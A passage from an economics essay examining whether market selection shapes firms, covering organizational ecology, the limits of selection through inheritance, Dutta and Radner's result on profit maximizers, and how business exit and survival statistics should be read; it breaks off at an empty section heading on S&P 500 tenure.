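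The simple formula also fits old industries poorly. Dobrev, Kim and Carroll (2002), in *The Evolution of Organizational Niches*, report that the United States had more than 300 carmakers within fifteen years of the industry's start. By the eve of the Second World War, more than nine in ten of the producers operating at the beginning of the century had failed or left. The formula predicts that when the number of firms falls back to a low level, the death rate should return to the high rate of an unfamiliar trade, but car companies were still familiar in 1950. Hannan later proposed that the effects of density weaken as an industry ages. This fits the history better, but it also makes it easier for the model to fit almost any history.

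### Firms that change and survive

Many firms do change, and much economic growth comes from improvements by existing firms. Among the European carmakers, between 28% and 41% of firms, depending on the country, shifted the midpoint of their engine range at least once. That share is high given that half the firms in the industry were gone within about two years.

Hannan and Freeman can answer that most improvements do not change a firm's core. A factory can halve its waste without changing its goals, its chain of command or its customers. But it is hard to decide beforehand what counts as core. Kelly and Amburgey classed an airline's merger with a similar airline as peripheral and its purchase of an unrelated business as core, which is sensible but not the only possible choice. If researchers waited to see which changes proved fatal and then called those core, no evidence could count against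 the theory.

Kelly and Amburgey chose their categories in advance and studied 136 American airlines between 1962 and 1985. In 1978 the government stopped controlling fares and entry, which gave the airlines good reason to change. But they did not change more after deregulation, and by three of four measures they became less likely to alter their strategy. Older airlines were also less likely than young ones to make some kinds of change, as the theory predicts.

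But airlines that changed strategy were not significantly more likely to fail, which counts against the theory's central claim. The sample was small, with 89 strategic changes and 62 failures, so the study could have missed a moderate effect. Earlier tests also had mixed results. Two of four types of core change were associated with more failures among voluntary organizations in Toronto, as were three of eight among Californian savings and loan associations.

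Dobrev and colleagues are more confident, and count most well-designed studies as supporting the theory, including work on newspapers, telephone companies and banks, though Hannan has an obvious interest in that verdict. In their own results, British carmakers in their first three years were 2.6 times as likely to exit if they repositioned, and French ones 1.9 times as likely. For older firms in both countries the increase was about 40%, and for German firms of any age it was about 50%.

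Firms may try something new because they are already in trouble, which would make repositioning a symptom of failure rather than its cause. The researchers found that French and British firms with many close rivals repositioned more often, and they allowed for crowding and size in their estimates. But they lacked exact output figures for 81% of French and German firms and 62% of British ones, so they estimated those firms' size. A carmaker whose orders had collapsed might well launch a new engine and then close, and the data would contain little evidence of the collapse.

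Change may be worth the risk even if it is dangerous. Ecologists now separate the danger of the change itself from the merits of what the firm changes into. Suppose a firm faces a 12% chance of exit every year if it stays as it is. If it reorganizes, the chance doubles to 24% for one year and then settles at 8%. After four years, a firm that reorganized is slightly less likely to have survived than one that did not (59% against 60%). After ten years, it is more likely to have survived (36% against 28%).

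The calculation assumes that the added risk from reorganizing fades with time. Such studies usually find that it does, but Dobrev and colleagues found no clear sign of this among carmakers. If a reorganized firm's risk stayed 40% higher than it otherwise would be, the 8% would become 11.2%. The firm would then have gone through a dangerous year to reach a position hardly safer than the one it left.

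## The view that selection among firms is shallow and need not favour profit

Alchian, Friedman, Hannan and Freeman disagree about what keeps a firm alive, but all treat survival as a strong influence on what firms are like. Some critics reply that new firms resemble old ones too little for the effects of selection to accumulate across generations. Others accept that markets select, but argue that the firms most likely to survive are not those that earn the most for their owners.

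### Human purpose and the biological analogy

In 1952 the economist Edith Penrose attacked Alchian's comparison with natural selection, along with two biological analogies by her fellow economist Kenneth Boulding. Levallois traces her reasons in *Why were biological analogies in economics “a bad thing”?*. She held that an analogy explains something only if the two processes have enough in common. Firms, unlike organisms, change because people want them to, usually for profit. If we call an innovation a chance mutation, we leave out the person who was trying to produce it.

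Penrose also thought the analogy made the growth of large firms look natural and even inevitable, and so drew attention away from public policy. She cited John D. Rockefeller, who compared the growth of a large business to breeding a rose, in which the gardener sacrifices the early buds.

Selection can operate on deliberate choices. Drug companies design their compounds deliberately, and trials still eliminate most of them. But deliberate choice could also explain the behaviour we observe without selection. If most bakers keep their ovens full, those who left them half empty may have gone bankrupt, or bakers may have worked out that full ovens are more profitable. Penrose's objection therefore weakens Friedman's argument more than his conclusion, because owners who aim at profit and are good at it will behave roughly as he predicted even without selection. She later softened her view, and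 according to Levallois, by 1995 she was praising the growth of evolutionary thinking in economics.

### How much bankruptcy can explain

Yudkowsky accepts that incompetent corporations go bust, leaving more competent survivors, but he thinks this kind of selection has only a limited effect. He compares it to selection among stars. Stars that burn out soon after forming are less likely to be visible at any given time, so the stars we see tend to be long-lived. But new stars do not copy old ones, so stars will not acquire complicated machinery for burning longer, however long this selection continues.

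Organisms did acquire complicated machinery, because DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters each generation. By Yudkowsky's figures, a gene that gives a 3% advantage needs 768 generations to spread, and only then can selection favour another gene that depends on it. He thinks corporations would have had at most ten generations so far, even if they copied themselves perfectly.

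He measures selection's contribution in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no choice. If one firm in 32 survives, survival supplies at most five bits, because five such choices distinguish 32 possibilities. If describing how a supermarket chain works takes a thousand such choices, people must have made almost all of them by thinking.

How far selection can raise the quality of new firms depends heavily on how well they copy their parents. Suppose selection raises the average quality of each generation's survivors by one point, and new firms keep a fraction $r$ of their parents' lead over what founders would achieve unaided. The lead of new firms then approaches $r/(1-r)$ points. If $r$ is 0.5, the limit is one point, and new firms are 94% of the way there after four generations. If $r$ is 0.9, the limit is nine points, and if it is 0.99, the limit is 99.

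This is a strong argument against the idea that markets evolved the modern corporation the way nature evolved the eye, but a much weaker one against selection for simple traits. Refusing to borrow, for example, is a yes-or-no policy, and a few rounds of bankruptcy could make it noticeably more or less common.

### What new firms take from old ones

The best evidence on how closely new firms resemble old ones comes from spin-offs, firms whose founders used to work for another firm in the same industry. Klepper (2009), in *The Origin and Growth of Industry Clusters*, traced the origins of 714 American carmakers that entered by 1925 and counted 142 spin-offs. Their yearly hazard of exit was 34% lower than that of start-ups whose founders had no such background. Makers of leading cars produced spin-offs at a higher rate than other firms. The nine spin-offs that came from these leading firms and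 started at the largest sizes had a hazard 87% lower still.

So successful carmakers had more spin-offs, and those spin-offs did well, as cumulative selection requires. The pattern recurred in semiconductors. Fairchild produced 24 of the 91 spin-offs that Klepper counted, and three of those 24, Intel, National and Signetics, produced the most spin-offs in Silicon Valley after Fairchild itself.

But spin-offs may share their parents' tendency to survive without sharing their methods. Klepper's model assumes that a spin-off can be highly competent only if its parent was, and he tests the implications of this assumption without observing competence directly. Talented engineers may have sought jobs at Olds Motor Works, the first great firm in Detroit, and would perhaps have founded good companies anyway. Firms that moved into cars from other trades had a hazard 37% below that of start-ups, although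 they had no carmaker as a parent. *Scaling Production*, a re-examination of Klepper's account of Detroit, notes that his account relies mainly on firm survival.

Argyres and Mostafa, in *Knowledge Inheritance, Vertical Integration and Entrant Survival in the Early U.S. Auto Industry*, found that a spin-off was more likely to do a key step of production in-house if its parent did, even after they allowed for how specialized the assets were. This is closer to inheritance in Hodgson and Knudsen's sense, though it concerns one decision early in a firm's life.

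Law firms allow a more detailed test, because directories list who worked where and at what rank. Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, followed 513 law partnerships in Silicon Valley from 1946 to 1996. In 137 of them, or 27%, a founder had worked at another Silicon Valley firm within the previous three years. The new firm was closer to this parent firm in its areas of practice and its number of junior lawyers per partner if the founder had been a name partner, one of the people the parent was named after. Firms founded by ordinary partners resembled their parents no more than firms founded by junior lawyers did.

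In their first six years, descendants were about 38% less likely to fail in a given year than firms without local parents, but Phillips found no significant difference after that. Descendants whose parent had recently failed were about 2.3 times as likely to fail as other descendants, which suggests that founders carry bad routines with them as well as good ones. They may also carry routines that suit only the old firm. Coming from a large firm helped lower-ranked founders but hurt name partners, who had the most invested in the old firm's way of working.

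A parent firm's risk of failure also rose about fourfold when a member left to found a new firm, then gradually declined. Phillips controlled for ordinary departures, but lawyers may well have left to start their own firms because they expected the parent to run into trouble.

These shares roughly limit how much firms can inherit through their founders. In the earlier industry, type A levelled off at 60% when entrants ignored the survivors and approached 100% when all of them copied. If 27% of entrants copied the survivors perfectly and the rest split evenly, A would level off at about 64%, or 63% with the carmakers' 20%. This estimate is crude, since successful firms have more spin-offs than others, and unrelated firms also imitate one another. Some of the law firms without local parents must also have had founders who learned their trade elsewhere. Still, it suggests that Yudkowsky is right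 about descent, and that anyone who thinks selection among firms accumulates must attribute most of that accumulation to imitation.

### Firm cultures last, but lasting is not inheritance

Yudkowsky expected poor inheritance because he thought much of a corporation's personality comes from its key officers. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cast doubt on this in *Set in Stone*. They scored 6,917 companies from 2002 to 2021 by how much executives used language about innovation, integrity, quality, respect and teamwork on earnings calls, where companies discuss their results with investors. They sorted the companies into four groups by score and followed each group for ten years. The gaps between the groups narrowed but remained large.

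The identity of the firm accounted for 86% of the variation in culture scores, and that of the chief executive for 13%. Among chief executives who had moved between firms, the chief executive's share fell to about 1%. A firm's score when it went public predicted its later scores, even after the founders had left. Chief executives whose values did not match the firm's were more likely to leave within three years. Talk on earnings calls is an imperfect measure of how people behave at work, but employee reviews, including reviews of private firms, showed similar persistence.

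A trait can persist within a firm without being passed on to new firms. A company may keep the same culture for forty years and then close without descendants or imitators. But persistence does keep a trait stable long enough for selection to act on it. That helps Friedman's argument, which relied partly on successful firms growing and so does not need them to have descendants. It also fits Hannan and Freeman's picture of inertia.

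The study's evidence on where cultures come from supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. Founders who grew up in racially diverse places tended to create stronger cultures, and founders who started their careers in a recession tended to create weaker ones. Neither experience depends much on which earlier firms survived. Li and colleagues did find that chief executives brought some influence from a former employer to the policies of their next firm, but this transfer is between existing firms and concerns policies more than culture.

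### Why the firm that pays its owners most is sure to fail

Friedman's argument fails if the surviving firms are not profit maximizers, even if inheritance is perfect. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, proved that in their model a profit-maximizing firm will certainly fail, while some firms that do not maximize profit can last forever.

They define profit as the expected present value of everything the firm will pay out to its owners and investors. They do not use earnings, because a firm that maximized its lifetime earnings would never pay out anything. Annual earnings are random, with mean $m$ and variance $s$, and every course of action carries some risk. Whatever the firm does not pay out adds to its capital, and the firm fails if its capital reaches zero. Returns to capital also decrease, so additional capital eventually adds little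 to earnings.

A pound kept in the firm protects it against a run of losses, and this protection is worth a lot when capital is low. An extra pound adds less protection as capital grows, until at some level, $b^*$, it is worth exactly as much in the firm as in the owners' hands. The owners do best to pay out nothing below $b^*$ and any capital in excess of it, so the firm's capital never stays above $b^*$, however well the firm does. Each time capital returns to that level, there is some chance that a run of losses will wipe the firm out before it gets back. Because the firm faces this risk again and again without limit, it will eventually fail.

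A firm that pays out a fixed amount $w$ each year, less than its average earnings, has no such ceiling. If it starts with capital $y$, then

$$\text{chance of surviving for ever} = 1 - e^{-2(m-w)y/s}$$

The table applies Dutta and Radner's formulas to a firm that earns £1 million a year on average, with an interest rate of 5%. The cautious firm starts with the same reserve as the maximizer but pays out only £0.5 million a year.

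| Standard deviation of yearly earnings | Maximizer's reserve, $b^*$ | Maximizer's expected life | Cautious firm's chance of surviving for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1m | £3.6m | 618 years | 97% |
| £2m | £8.4m | 121 years | 88% |
| £3m | £12.0m | 48 years | 74% |

Investors could gain from financing the cautious firm if the costs of setting up were small. In the middle row, its payouts are worth about £9.4 million today, which is less than the £20 million for the maximizer's but more than the £8.4 million put in. Dutta and Radner show that competition for funds forces every firm to maximize only if the market return equals the most that any firm could offer. If some firms are more productive than the last one to get funding, their managers can satisfy investors and still have something left over for caution.

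They also let new firms enter at regular intervals. The number of maximizers levels off because they fail as fast as they enter, while the firms that will never fail keep accumulating. Eventually, practically none of the surviving firms are maximizers.

### What Friedman's defenders can say

The result is correct, but it may take a very long time to emerge. If ten maximizers and ten cautious firms of the kind in the middle row start up every year, the cautious firms would need more than 1,200 years to make up 90% of the total. Listed North American companies have a half-life of about a decade, so most disappear long before this difference could matter. The effect would be important mainly in industries where losses are large compared with average earnings.

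Friedman's defenders can also point to takeovers, which the model leaves out. A bidder who bought the cautious firm for £9.4 million and switched it to the maximizing policy would gain £10.6 million. Dutta and Radner accept that the threat of takeover would limit hoarding, though it might not end hoarding if takeovers were expensive. The maximizing firm also need not fail if investors will refinance it after each disaster. It disappears only if refinancing costs too much or grows more expensive each time.

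A different reply is that the number of surviving firms is the wrong measure. The maximizer's owners have taken their money out and can invest it elsewhere, so its death does not mean that it was badly run. A high death rate among firms could even be a sign that their owners are maximizing profit. Dutta and Radner themselves mention an earlier model in which cautious firms come to outnumber maximizers, while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth. If Friedman's claim is about who controls resources, that outcome fits it fairly well.

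Friedman's claim would hold fully if anyone could copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because no profit-seeking investor would then fund anything else. Even a short delay in copying leaves some room for other behaviour, so much depends on how quickly firms copy one another, as it does in Yudkowsky's argument.

In Dutta and Radner's main model, one firm's choices do not affect another's earnings. Schaffer shows in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that where firms have market power, a spiteful firm can gain an advantage over its rivals by sacrificing some of its own profit to reduce theirs further. Suppose two firms earn £10 million each, and one floods the market with cheap goods, cutting its own profit to £8 million and its rival's to £5 million. It is now less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than its rival. This works only if the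 firm is large enough to hurt its rivals, so it does not apply to a corner shop.

### When markets reward accurate beliefs

Friedman's argument has a counterpart in finance, which is that people with wrong beliefs lose their money to people with right ones. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, worked out when this is true. It holds, other things being equal, if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade claims on every possible future event. Trade then leaves no way to make one person better off without making someone else worse off. In any such outcome, two traders A and B satisfy

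$$\frac{u_A'(c_A)}{u_B'(c_B)} = k\,\frac{\beta_B^{\,t}\,p_B}{\beta_A^{\,t}\,p_A}$$

Here $u'(c)$ is how much a trader values a little more consumption, $\beta$ is the trader's patience, $p$ is the probability the trader gave in advance to the events that happened, and $k$ is a constant. If B's forecasts are worse than A's, $p_B$ shrinks relative to $p_A$ and the right-hand side falls towards zero. When the economy's total output is limited, that can happen only if B's consumption falls almost to zero, which makes B value a little more of it very highly. In effect, B keeps buying claims on events that happen less often than B expects.

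A and B bet on a coin that comes up heads 60% of the time. A knows this, while B thinks the coin is fair. They start equally rich and are equally patient. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, A will have 88% of their combined wealth after 100 tosses with 60 heads, and 98% after 200 tosses with 120 heads.

The same equation shows that saving matters as well as accuracy. If B gives next year's consumption 98% of the weight of this year's and A gives it only 95%, B saves more and will eventually own nearly everything, despite being wrong about the coin. Among traders who learn from experience, the market also favours those who consider fewer possibilities, provided that the truth is one of them. In a later paper, Blume and Easley showed that the known conditions for survival are necessary but not sufficient, so a trader can meet them and still be wiped out.

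Massari points out in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* that driving out everyone but the most accurate trader also destroys any gain from averaging the beliefs of people whose errors run in opposite directions.

When markets are incomplete, the equation no longer has to hold, and Blume and Easley found that tastes can then affect who survives. Suppose people can buy only a savings bond. Someone who wrongly expects a disaster will save heavily, and nobody can profit from her mistake by selling her overpriced disaster insurance. She may become richer than a neighbour who judged the risk correctly.

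Most firms are closer to the bond example than to the coin. A bakery's owner cannot trade claims on whether her street will lose its foot traffic, and people who think her plans foolish have no easy way to bet against her. Friedman's view is easier to defend for large listed companies, whose shares and debts investors can buy, sell and often bet against. But even there, the theorem implies only that wealth will move towards accurate and patient investors, not that the companies they own will maximize profit.

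## How often firms exit, and what an exit means

Hanson's argument began from the claim that most firms die within about five years. That is nearly right for the United States, where Axios (2025) reported that 51.6% of the private businesses that opened in the year to March 2019 were still operating five years later, despite the pandemic. Survival was lower in Spain, where 42.4% of firms born in 2019 lasted five years, according to *Demografía Armonizada de Empresas* (2026), a release from INE, the national statistics office.

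About one in ten businesses dies each year. According to figures in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics* (2026), about 1.23 million private American establishments, roughly 13% of the total, closed for good in the four quarters to March 2025. Eurostat's *3.5 million new businesses opened in 2024 in the EU* (2026) reports 3.1 million deaths among the European Union's 34 million enterprises, or 9.2%.

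The difference between the American and European figures doesn't show that American competition is harsher, because the two offices count different things. The American figure covers only establishments with employees, while the European one covers whole enterprises, many of which are one person working alone. The 3.4 million enterprises born in the EU in 2022 created only 3.7 million jobs, according to Eurostat's *Business demography statistics* (2025).

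Neither figure is meant to include acquisitions. Eurostat leaves out enterprises that closed solely because of a merger, a break-up or a restructuring. The Bureau of Labor Statistics tries to follow each workplace through a change of owner, first with state records and then by matching names, addresses and phone numbers. It acknowledges that missed matches inflate the number of closings.

Recorded death rates also depend on how each country maintains its business register. Preliminary rates for 2024 range from 3.9% in Greece to 29.2% in Estonia, and it is hard to believe that competition alone makes firms seven times as likely to close in Estonia. If officials rarely update a register, it will contain many firms that stopped trading years ago. When officials finally remove these firms, they can all appear to have died at once.

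Exit rates also depend on when closings are counted. The U.S. Census Bureau's Business Dynamics Statistics, which cover 1978 to 2023, calculate the exit rate by dividing a year's exits by the average number of establishments in that year and the one before. Because they compare one March with the next, they miss a café that opens in April and closes the following January. Quarterly figures would include it, but they also include temporary closings, since many workplaces that shut in one quarter reopen later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics therefore waits three more quarters before it classifies a closing as a death. Workplaces that closed in the second quarter of 2020 had employed 2.9 million people, but those later classified as deaths had employed only 1.15 million.

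The sum of four quarterly death rates for American establishments rose from about 11% in 2019 to 13% in the year to March 2025. Tougher competition may be one reason. Another may be that establishments have been opening at a higher rate since the second half of 2020, and new ones are the most likely to close.

### Exit rates by age

The Bureau of Labor Statistics followed private establishments born in March 2013 for ten years. The exit rates in the last column come from dividing each year's survivors by the previous year's.

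| Years since birth | Still open | Exit rate during that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.6% | 20.4% |
| 2 | 68.9% | 13.4% |
| 3 | 61.4% | 10.9% |
| 5 | 50.6% | 8.5% |
| 8 | 39.9% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 34.7% | 7.7% |

Survival keeps falling after ten years, but more slowly. Rim (2025), in *Half of new US companies disappear within 5 years*, reports that roughly one in five companies survive for twenty years and 13% for thirty. Given that a third survive for ten years, these figures imply that about 5% of the remaining companies exit each year in the second decade and about 4% in the third.

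The first-year survival rate looks stable, even though retailing, communications and finance changed a great deal between 1994 and 2013. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *18 percent of businesses opening in March 1994 remained open* (2018), 79.6% of the 569,419 establishments that opened in March 1994 survived their first year, the same as the figure for 2013.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Business Employment Dynamics Frequently Asked Questions* explains that these tables count each new branch of an existing chain as a birth, which makes them an imperfect guide to how well new firms survive. If such branches last longer than independent start-ups, new firms survive at a lower rate than the tables suggest.

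Differences between industries are smaller than their reputations suggest. Restaurants and hotels did slightly better than average, with 38.2% of the 2013 cohort open after ten years. Mining and oil did worst, at 24.5%, and much of the shortfall came in a single year. Between March 2015 and March 2016, during a slump in oil prices, 23% of the cohort's surviving mining and oil establishments closed, about twice the rate for all private-sector businesses of the same age. Some of them were presumably worse run than the survivors, but much of the extra mortality was due to the price of oil, so a researcher who compared closure rates across industries that year would learn little about management.

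A high survival rate is not a sign of a thriving economy. In Axios's figures, West Virginia had the highest five-year survival rate of any state, at 57.6%, and Washington had the lowest, at 41.1%. Utah, which does well on growth and employment, was slightly below the national average. One possible reason is that owners compare their business with what else they could be doing. Someone running a mediocre shop will give it up sooner in a city full of well-paid jobs than in a town with few. Equally well-run shops would then have a higher exit rate in the richer place.

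### Why counting jobs gives a different picture

Establishments that died in the four quarters to March 2025 made up 13% of all establishments but less than 3% of private employment. They averaged about three workers, compared with about fourteen for all American establishments.

Because firms differ in size, the share of firms that close can differ widely from the share of jobs lost. A town with ninety firms of 3 workers and ten firms of 100 would lose 12% of its firms but 2.8% of its jobs if twelve of the small firms closed in a year. If one of the large firms closed instead, the town would lose 1% of its firms and 7.9% of its jobs.

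New businesses fail at a high rate, but few people work in them. In March 2025, establishments less than a year old made up 11% of the American total and employed 3% of workers, according to the Oregon Employment Department's *The Age of Oregon’s Private Business Establishments*. Those opened before March 1993 made up 14% of the total and employed 38% of workers.

Whole firms show the same pattern. The table adds up the four quarters of 2025 in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' release.

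| Size of firm | Jobs lost at closing firms | As a share of jobs in that size class | Jobs lost at shrinking firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 49 employees | 3.68 million | about 10% | 8.68 million |
| 50 to 249 | 130,000 | about 0.6% | 3.98 million |
| 250 or more | 18,000 | about 0.02% | 7.15 million |

On these figures large firms hardly ever close, but two conventions exaggerate the point. The bureau splits each firm's loss among the size classes it passes through on the way down. If a firm of 300 closes, 51 of the lost jobs go to the top class, 200 to the middle one and 49 to the bottom. (That gives a rough ceiling on large closures. Each one puts 200 jobs into the middle class, which lost 130,000, so there can have been at most about 650.)

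The second convention, which probably matters more, is that a firm counts as closing only in the quarter when its employment reaches zero. If a department-store chain cuts all 10,000 of its jobs over a year and has 40 employees left when it closes, 9,960 of the lost jobs will be counted under shrinking firms and 40 under closing firms. Firms absorbed by a buyer should not appear as closures.

Factory closures are similarly concentrated among small plants. Poleg found in *Factory Closures Are Concentrated Among Small and Young Establishments* that the smallest plants accounted for 77.1% of closures in a chart of the bureau's data. The chart leaves out plants with 100 or more workers.

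Shrinking firms shed far more jobs than closing ones. About 84% of the jobs that American firms cut in 2025 were at firms that stayed in business. Some of those cuts were seasonal, and some were made by firms that are adapting and will later grow again. Still, exit rates mainly describe what happens to small firms, so if markets do favour some large firms over others, most of the evidence will be in which ones grow and which shrink, as Friedman's argument would suggest.

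### How long listed companies last

Stock-market data cover the large companies that barely affect the official death rates. Daepp and colleagues used data for 1950 to 2009 from Compustat, a commercial database of company accounts. Of the 28,853 companies in the data, they kept the 26,561 that reported sales at least once.

Many of the companies in such data were still alive when the records stopped, so we know only their minimum lifespans. Statisticians call these lifespans censored. A company that listed in 1990 and was still reporting in 2009 lived at least nineteen years, and perhaps far longer. Roughly a quarter of the sample was censored.

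Leaving such companies out gives badly misleading answers. Suppose ten companies list in the same year and a researcher follows them for ten years. Five exit, after 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 years, and five are still there at the end. If the hazard rate is constant, the best estimate of it is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{\text{number of exits}}{\text{total company-years observed}}, \qquad \text{half-life} = \frac{\ln 2}{\hat{\lambda}}$$

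The five companies that exited had operated for a total of 25 years. Those five alone give a hazard of 5/25, or 0.20 per year, and a half-life of 3.5 years, although nine of the ten companies were still operating after 3.5 years. Including the survivors' 50 years of operation lowers the hazard to 5/75, or about 0.07 per year, and raises the half-life to 10.4 years.

The same problem accounts for most of the spread in the published estimates.

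| Method | Companies still alive at the end | Half-life |
|---|---|---|
| Curve fitted to completed lives | left out | 7.0 years |
| Maximum likelihood (the formula above) | included | 11.9 years |
| Kaplan–Meier | included | 10.5 years |
| Nelson–Aalen | included | 10.8 years |

The Kaplan–Meier and Nelson–Aalen methods compare the number of companies that exit at each age with the number still under observation, without assuming a constant hazard. A censored company counts among those at risk until observation of it ends. Kaplan–Meier multiplies the yearly chances of survival, and Nelson–Aalen adds up the yearly hazards. Daepp and colleagues then fitted exponential curves to the results to get the half-lives.

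The 7.0-year half-life is too low because it is based only on companies that arrived and left within the period, which excludes most long-lived ones. A direct check on the companies that first reported in 1975 supports this, as it took almost twelve years for half of them to disappear. With a half-life of 7.0 years, about 5% of companies would be alive after thirty years, compared with about 17% with a half-life of 11.9 years.

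The margins of error don't help in choosing among the estimates, because they reflect only sampling error and assume the method is right. The 95% interval for the maximum-likelihood estimate runs from 11.93 to 11.95 years, a range of about a week.

The early records have a separate defect. Almost no company in the database dies before 1975, and all those already present in 1950 lasted at least nineteen years. Real stock markets don't behave like that, so the database's compilers most likely filled in its early years with companies that had survived until later.

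Daepp and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for 1975 to 2009 alone. The maximum-likelihood hazard fell from 0.058 to 0.051, which lengthens the half-life to about 13.6 years, although removing a bias towards long lives should have shortened it. The hazard from the curve fitted to completed lives rose from 0.098 to 0.131, probably because a shorter period excludes even more long-lived companies. Half-lives from the methods that include survivors changed by less than two years, so the estimate is still roughly a decade, perhaps slightly longer.

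### What a nearly constant hazard does and does not rule out

The hazard was nearly constant in every business sector, and for both mergers and other kinds of exit. In the official tables, the exit rate falls by more than half in the first few years, but this data covers companies only once they are listed. By then, a company has usually survived the years in which most new businesses close, and it may just have raised a large sum from investors. Companies exited slightly less often in their first few years on the market than they would have under a constant hazard, and those that were larger at the start lasted longer.

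The flat hazard curve is evidence against very large and lasting differences in risk among listed companies, but not against moderate ones, so it doesn't show that exit is random. When companies differ in risk, the riskier ones tend to exit early and the average hazard falls, but the fall is small unless the differences are large. In the made-up industry where type A exits at 8% and type B at 12%, a cohort that starts evenly split has an average hazard of 10%, which falls to 9.6% after ten years and 8.8% after thirty. A researcher could describe that as approximately constant, yet with copying entrants the same four-point gap took A to 79% of the industry in thirty years.

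The curves fitted to the Kaplan–Meier and Nelson–Aalen estimates level off before all the companies have died. Daepp and colleagues take this as a sign that more companies may live extremely long lives than would under a constant hazard. Their study therefore also does not show that all companies eventually die.

### How listed companies disappear

Most of these exits were not failures in any obvious sense.

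| Recorded cause of exit, 1950–2009 | Share of exits |
|---|---|
| Merger or acquisition | 45.1% |
| Other | 28.0% |
| Unlisted | 15.2% |
| Bankruptcy | 4.5% |
| Liquidation | 3.5% |
| Taken private | 2.8% |
| Reverse acquisition, leveraged buyout or new format | 1.2% |

An acquisition can be a sign that the acquired firm succeeded, that it was failing, or neither. Some founders build a firm to sell it, so the sale is a success. Other firms sell because they would otherwise run out of money. Daepp and colleagues suggest that mergers are on average roughly neutral, with firms joining and separating as the costs of dealing with each other change. The chance of being acquired stays steady as firms age, which is consistent with their suggestion but also with a mixture of successful sales and rescues.

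An acquisition's effect on the population depends on what the buyer does next. If a chain of 300 bakeries buys a rival with a better way of scheduling its ovens and adopts that method everywhere, the database records the rival as an exit even though its method has spread to 300 more shops. If the chain buys the rival to shut it down, the method may be gone, but the database records the same exit.

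Acquisitions can reverse the apparent direction of selection. Suppose that each year 8% of type A firms are bought and 2% fail, while 2% of type B firms are bought and 6% fail. The total exit rate is then 10% for A and 8% for B. Comparing only total exit rates would suggest that the market selects against A, even though B firms fail three times as often and buyers prefer A firms.

Companies that leave the stock exchange may still be operating. Those taken private have new owners and no longer publish accounts. "Unlisted" covers both companies that exchanges removed for falling below their standards and companies that decided the burdens of a listing outweighed its benefits. More than a quarter of the exits are classed as "other", and nobody can say much about those.

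Bankruptcy comes closest to the kind of exit Alchian had in mind, but it is an imperfect measure of failure. American law lets a bankrupt company reorganize its debts and keep trading, as several of the largest airlines have done, so the company may remain in the database. Liquidation doesn't always mean failure either, since the owners of a solvent business may choose to liquidate it because they think its assets are worth more sold separately.

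Small private businesses need a different breakdown, since few of them attract a takeover bid. Many owners who lose money sell the equipment, pay their debts from savings and close without filing for bankruptcy, so bankruptcies understate failure. Counting every closure as a failure overstates it, because owners also close when they retire, fall ill or take a better job. In *Redefining Business Success*, Brian Headd (2003) used an American census survey that asked owners of closed businesses how the business had been doing when they closed it, and about a third described it as successful. Owners may exaggerate their success, but they also know things that no register contains, such as whether the business was covering its costs when they retired.

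Bankruptcies can rise without changing the overall death rate much. Eurostat's *Business registrations down, bankruptcies up in Q2 2026* (2026) reported an increase in bankruptcies across the EU in that quarter. If 4.5% of European deaths were bankruptcies, as among the listed companies, a 20% increase in bankruptcies would raise a death rate of 9.2% by less than 0.1 percentage points. The true share in Europe may well be different, but it would have to be many times higher for bankruptcy figures to be usable as a measure of turnover.

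### From an exit rate to a failure rate

If 100 of 1,000 listed companies exit each year, and the exits divide as they did in Compustat, about 45 are mergers and acquisitions, 8 are bankruptcies or liquidations, and 43 are classed as "other" or "unlisted". Counting only the bankruptcies and liquidations as failures, the failure rate is 0.8% a year. If all 43 of the "other" and "unlisted" exits were also failures, the rate is 5.1%. It could be higher still if many of the acquisitions were rescues.

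If failure were the only way to exit, half the companies would still be operating after 86 years at the lower failure rate, and after 13 years at the higher one. Both figures assume that companies that left by other routes would have failed at the same rate as the rest. If buyers mostly acquire firms in trouble, takeovers remove companies that would otherwise have failed, and the observed failure rate is too low for the original group. If they acquire the strongest, the remaining companies are weaker than the original group, and the observed rate is too high.

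The failure rate therefore limits how much selection failure can produce. In the table below, an industry starts evenly split between type A and type B firms, 10% of firms exit in the first year, and entrants copy the survivors. In every row, B firms fail at twice the rate of A firms, and both types are equally likely to exit for other reasons. The third row treats two-thirds of exits as failures, on the generous assumption that a closure was a failure unless the owner in Headd's study called it successful.

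| Which exits are failures | Failure rate | A's share after 10 years | After 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcies and liquidations only | 0.8% | 51% | 54% |
| Those plus all "other" and "unlisted" | 5.1% | 59% | 76% |
| Two-thirds of all exits | 6.7% | 62% | 81% |
| All exits | 10% | 68% | 90% |

If a trait doubles a firm's chance of failure but affects only exits through bankruptcy and liquidation, thirty years of 10% turnover would barely change the industry's mix of firms, and in a small industry luck could easily hide the change. If every kind of exit depends on the trait, firms with it would nearly vanish in the same time. Listed companies could be anywhere between the first two rows, or beyond them if acquisitions also depend on the trait. Small private businesses are probably nearer the third row, so failure probably filters them more strongly than it filters the companies that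 employ most people.

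## Whether large companies are losing their places faster

Hanson's other figure, that the biggest firms last only about twenty years on the S&P 500, comes from a popular claim that large companies once kept their places for about sixty years and now lose them in under twenty. In IMD's *Why corporate lifespans are shrinking* (2026), the economist John Kay assumes the decline is real and partly blames the pursuit of shareholder value. Apollo's February 2026 chart, *Average tenure of companies in the S&P 500 index keeps declining*, puts average tenure at 61 years in 1958 and 15 in 2026.

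Richard Foster, a director of the consultancy McKinsey, and Sarah Kaplan made an early version of the claim that large companies are losing their places faster in a 2001 book. *Creative destruction*, an excerpt from the book, reports that companies on the first Standard and Poor's list, from the 1920s, stayed there for an average of 65 years, and that the "average anticipated tenure" was 10 years by 1998. Foster's 2012 report for another consultancy, Innosight, found that tenure fell from 61 years in 1958 to 25 in 1980 and 18 in 2012, according to a summary by Value Investing World (2014).

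### Where the 61 years came from

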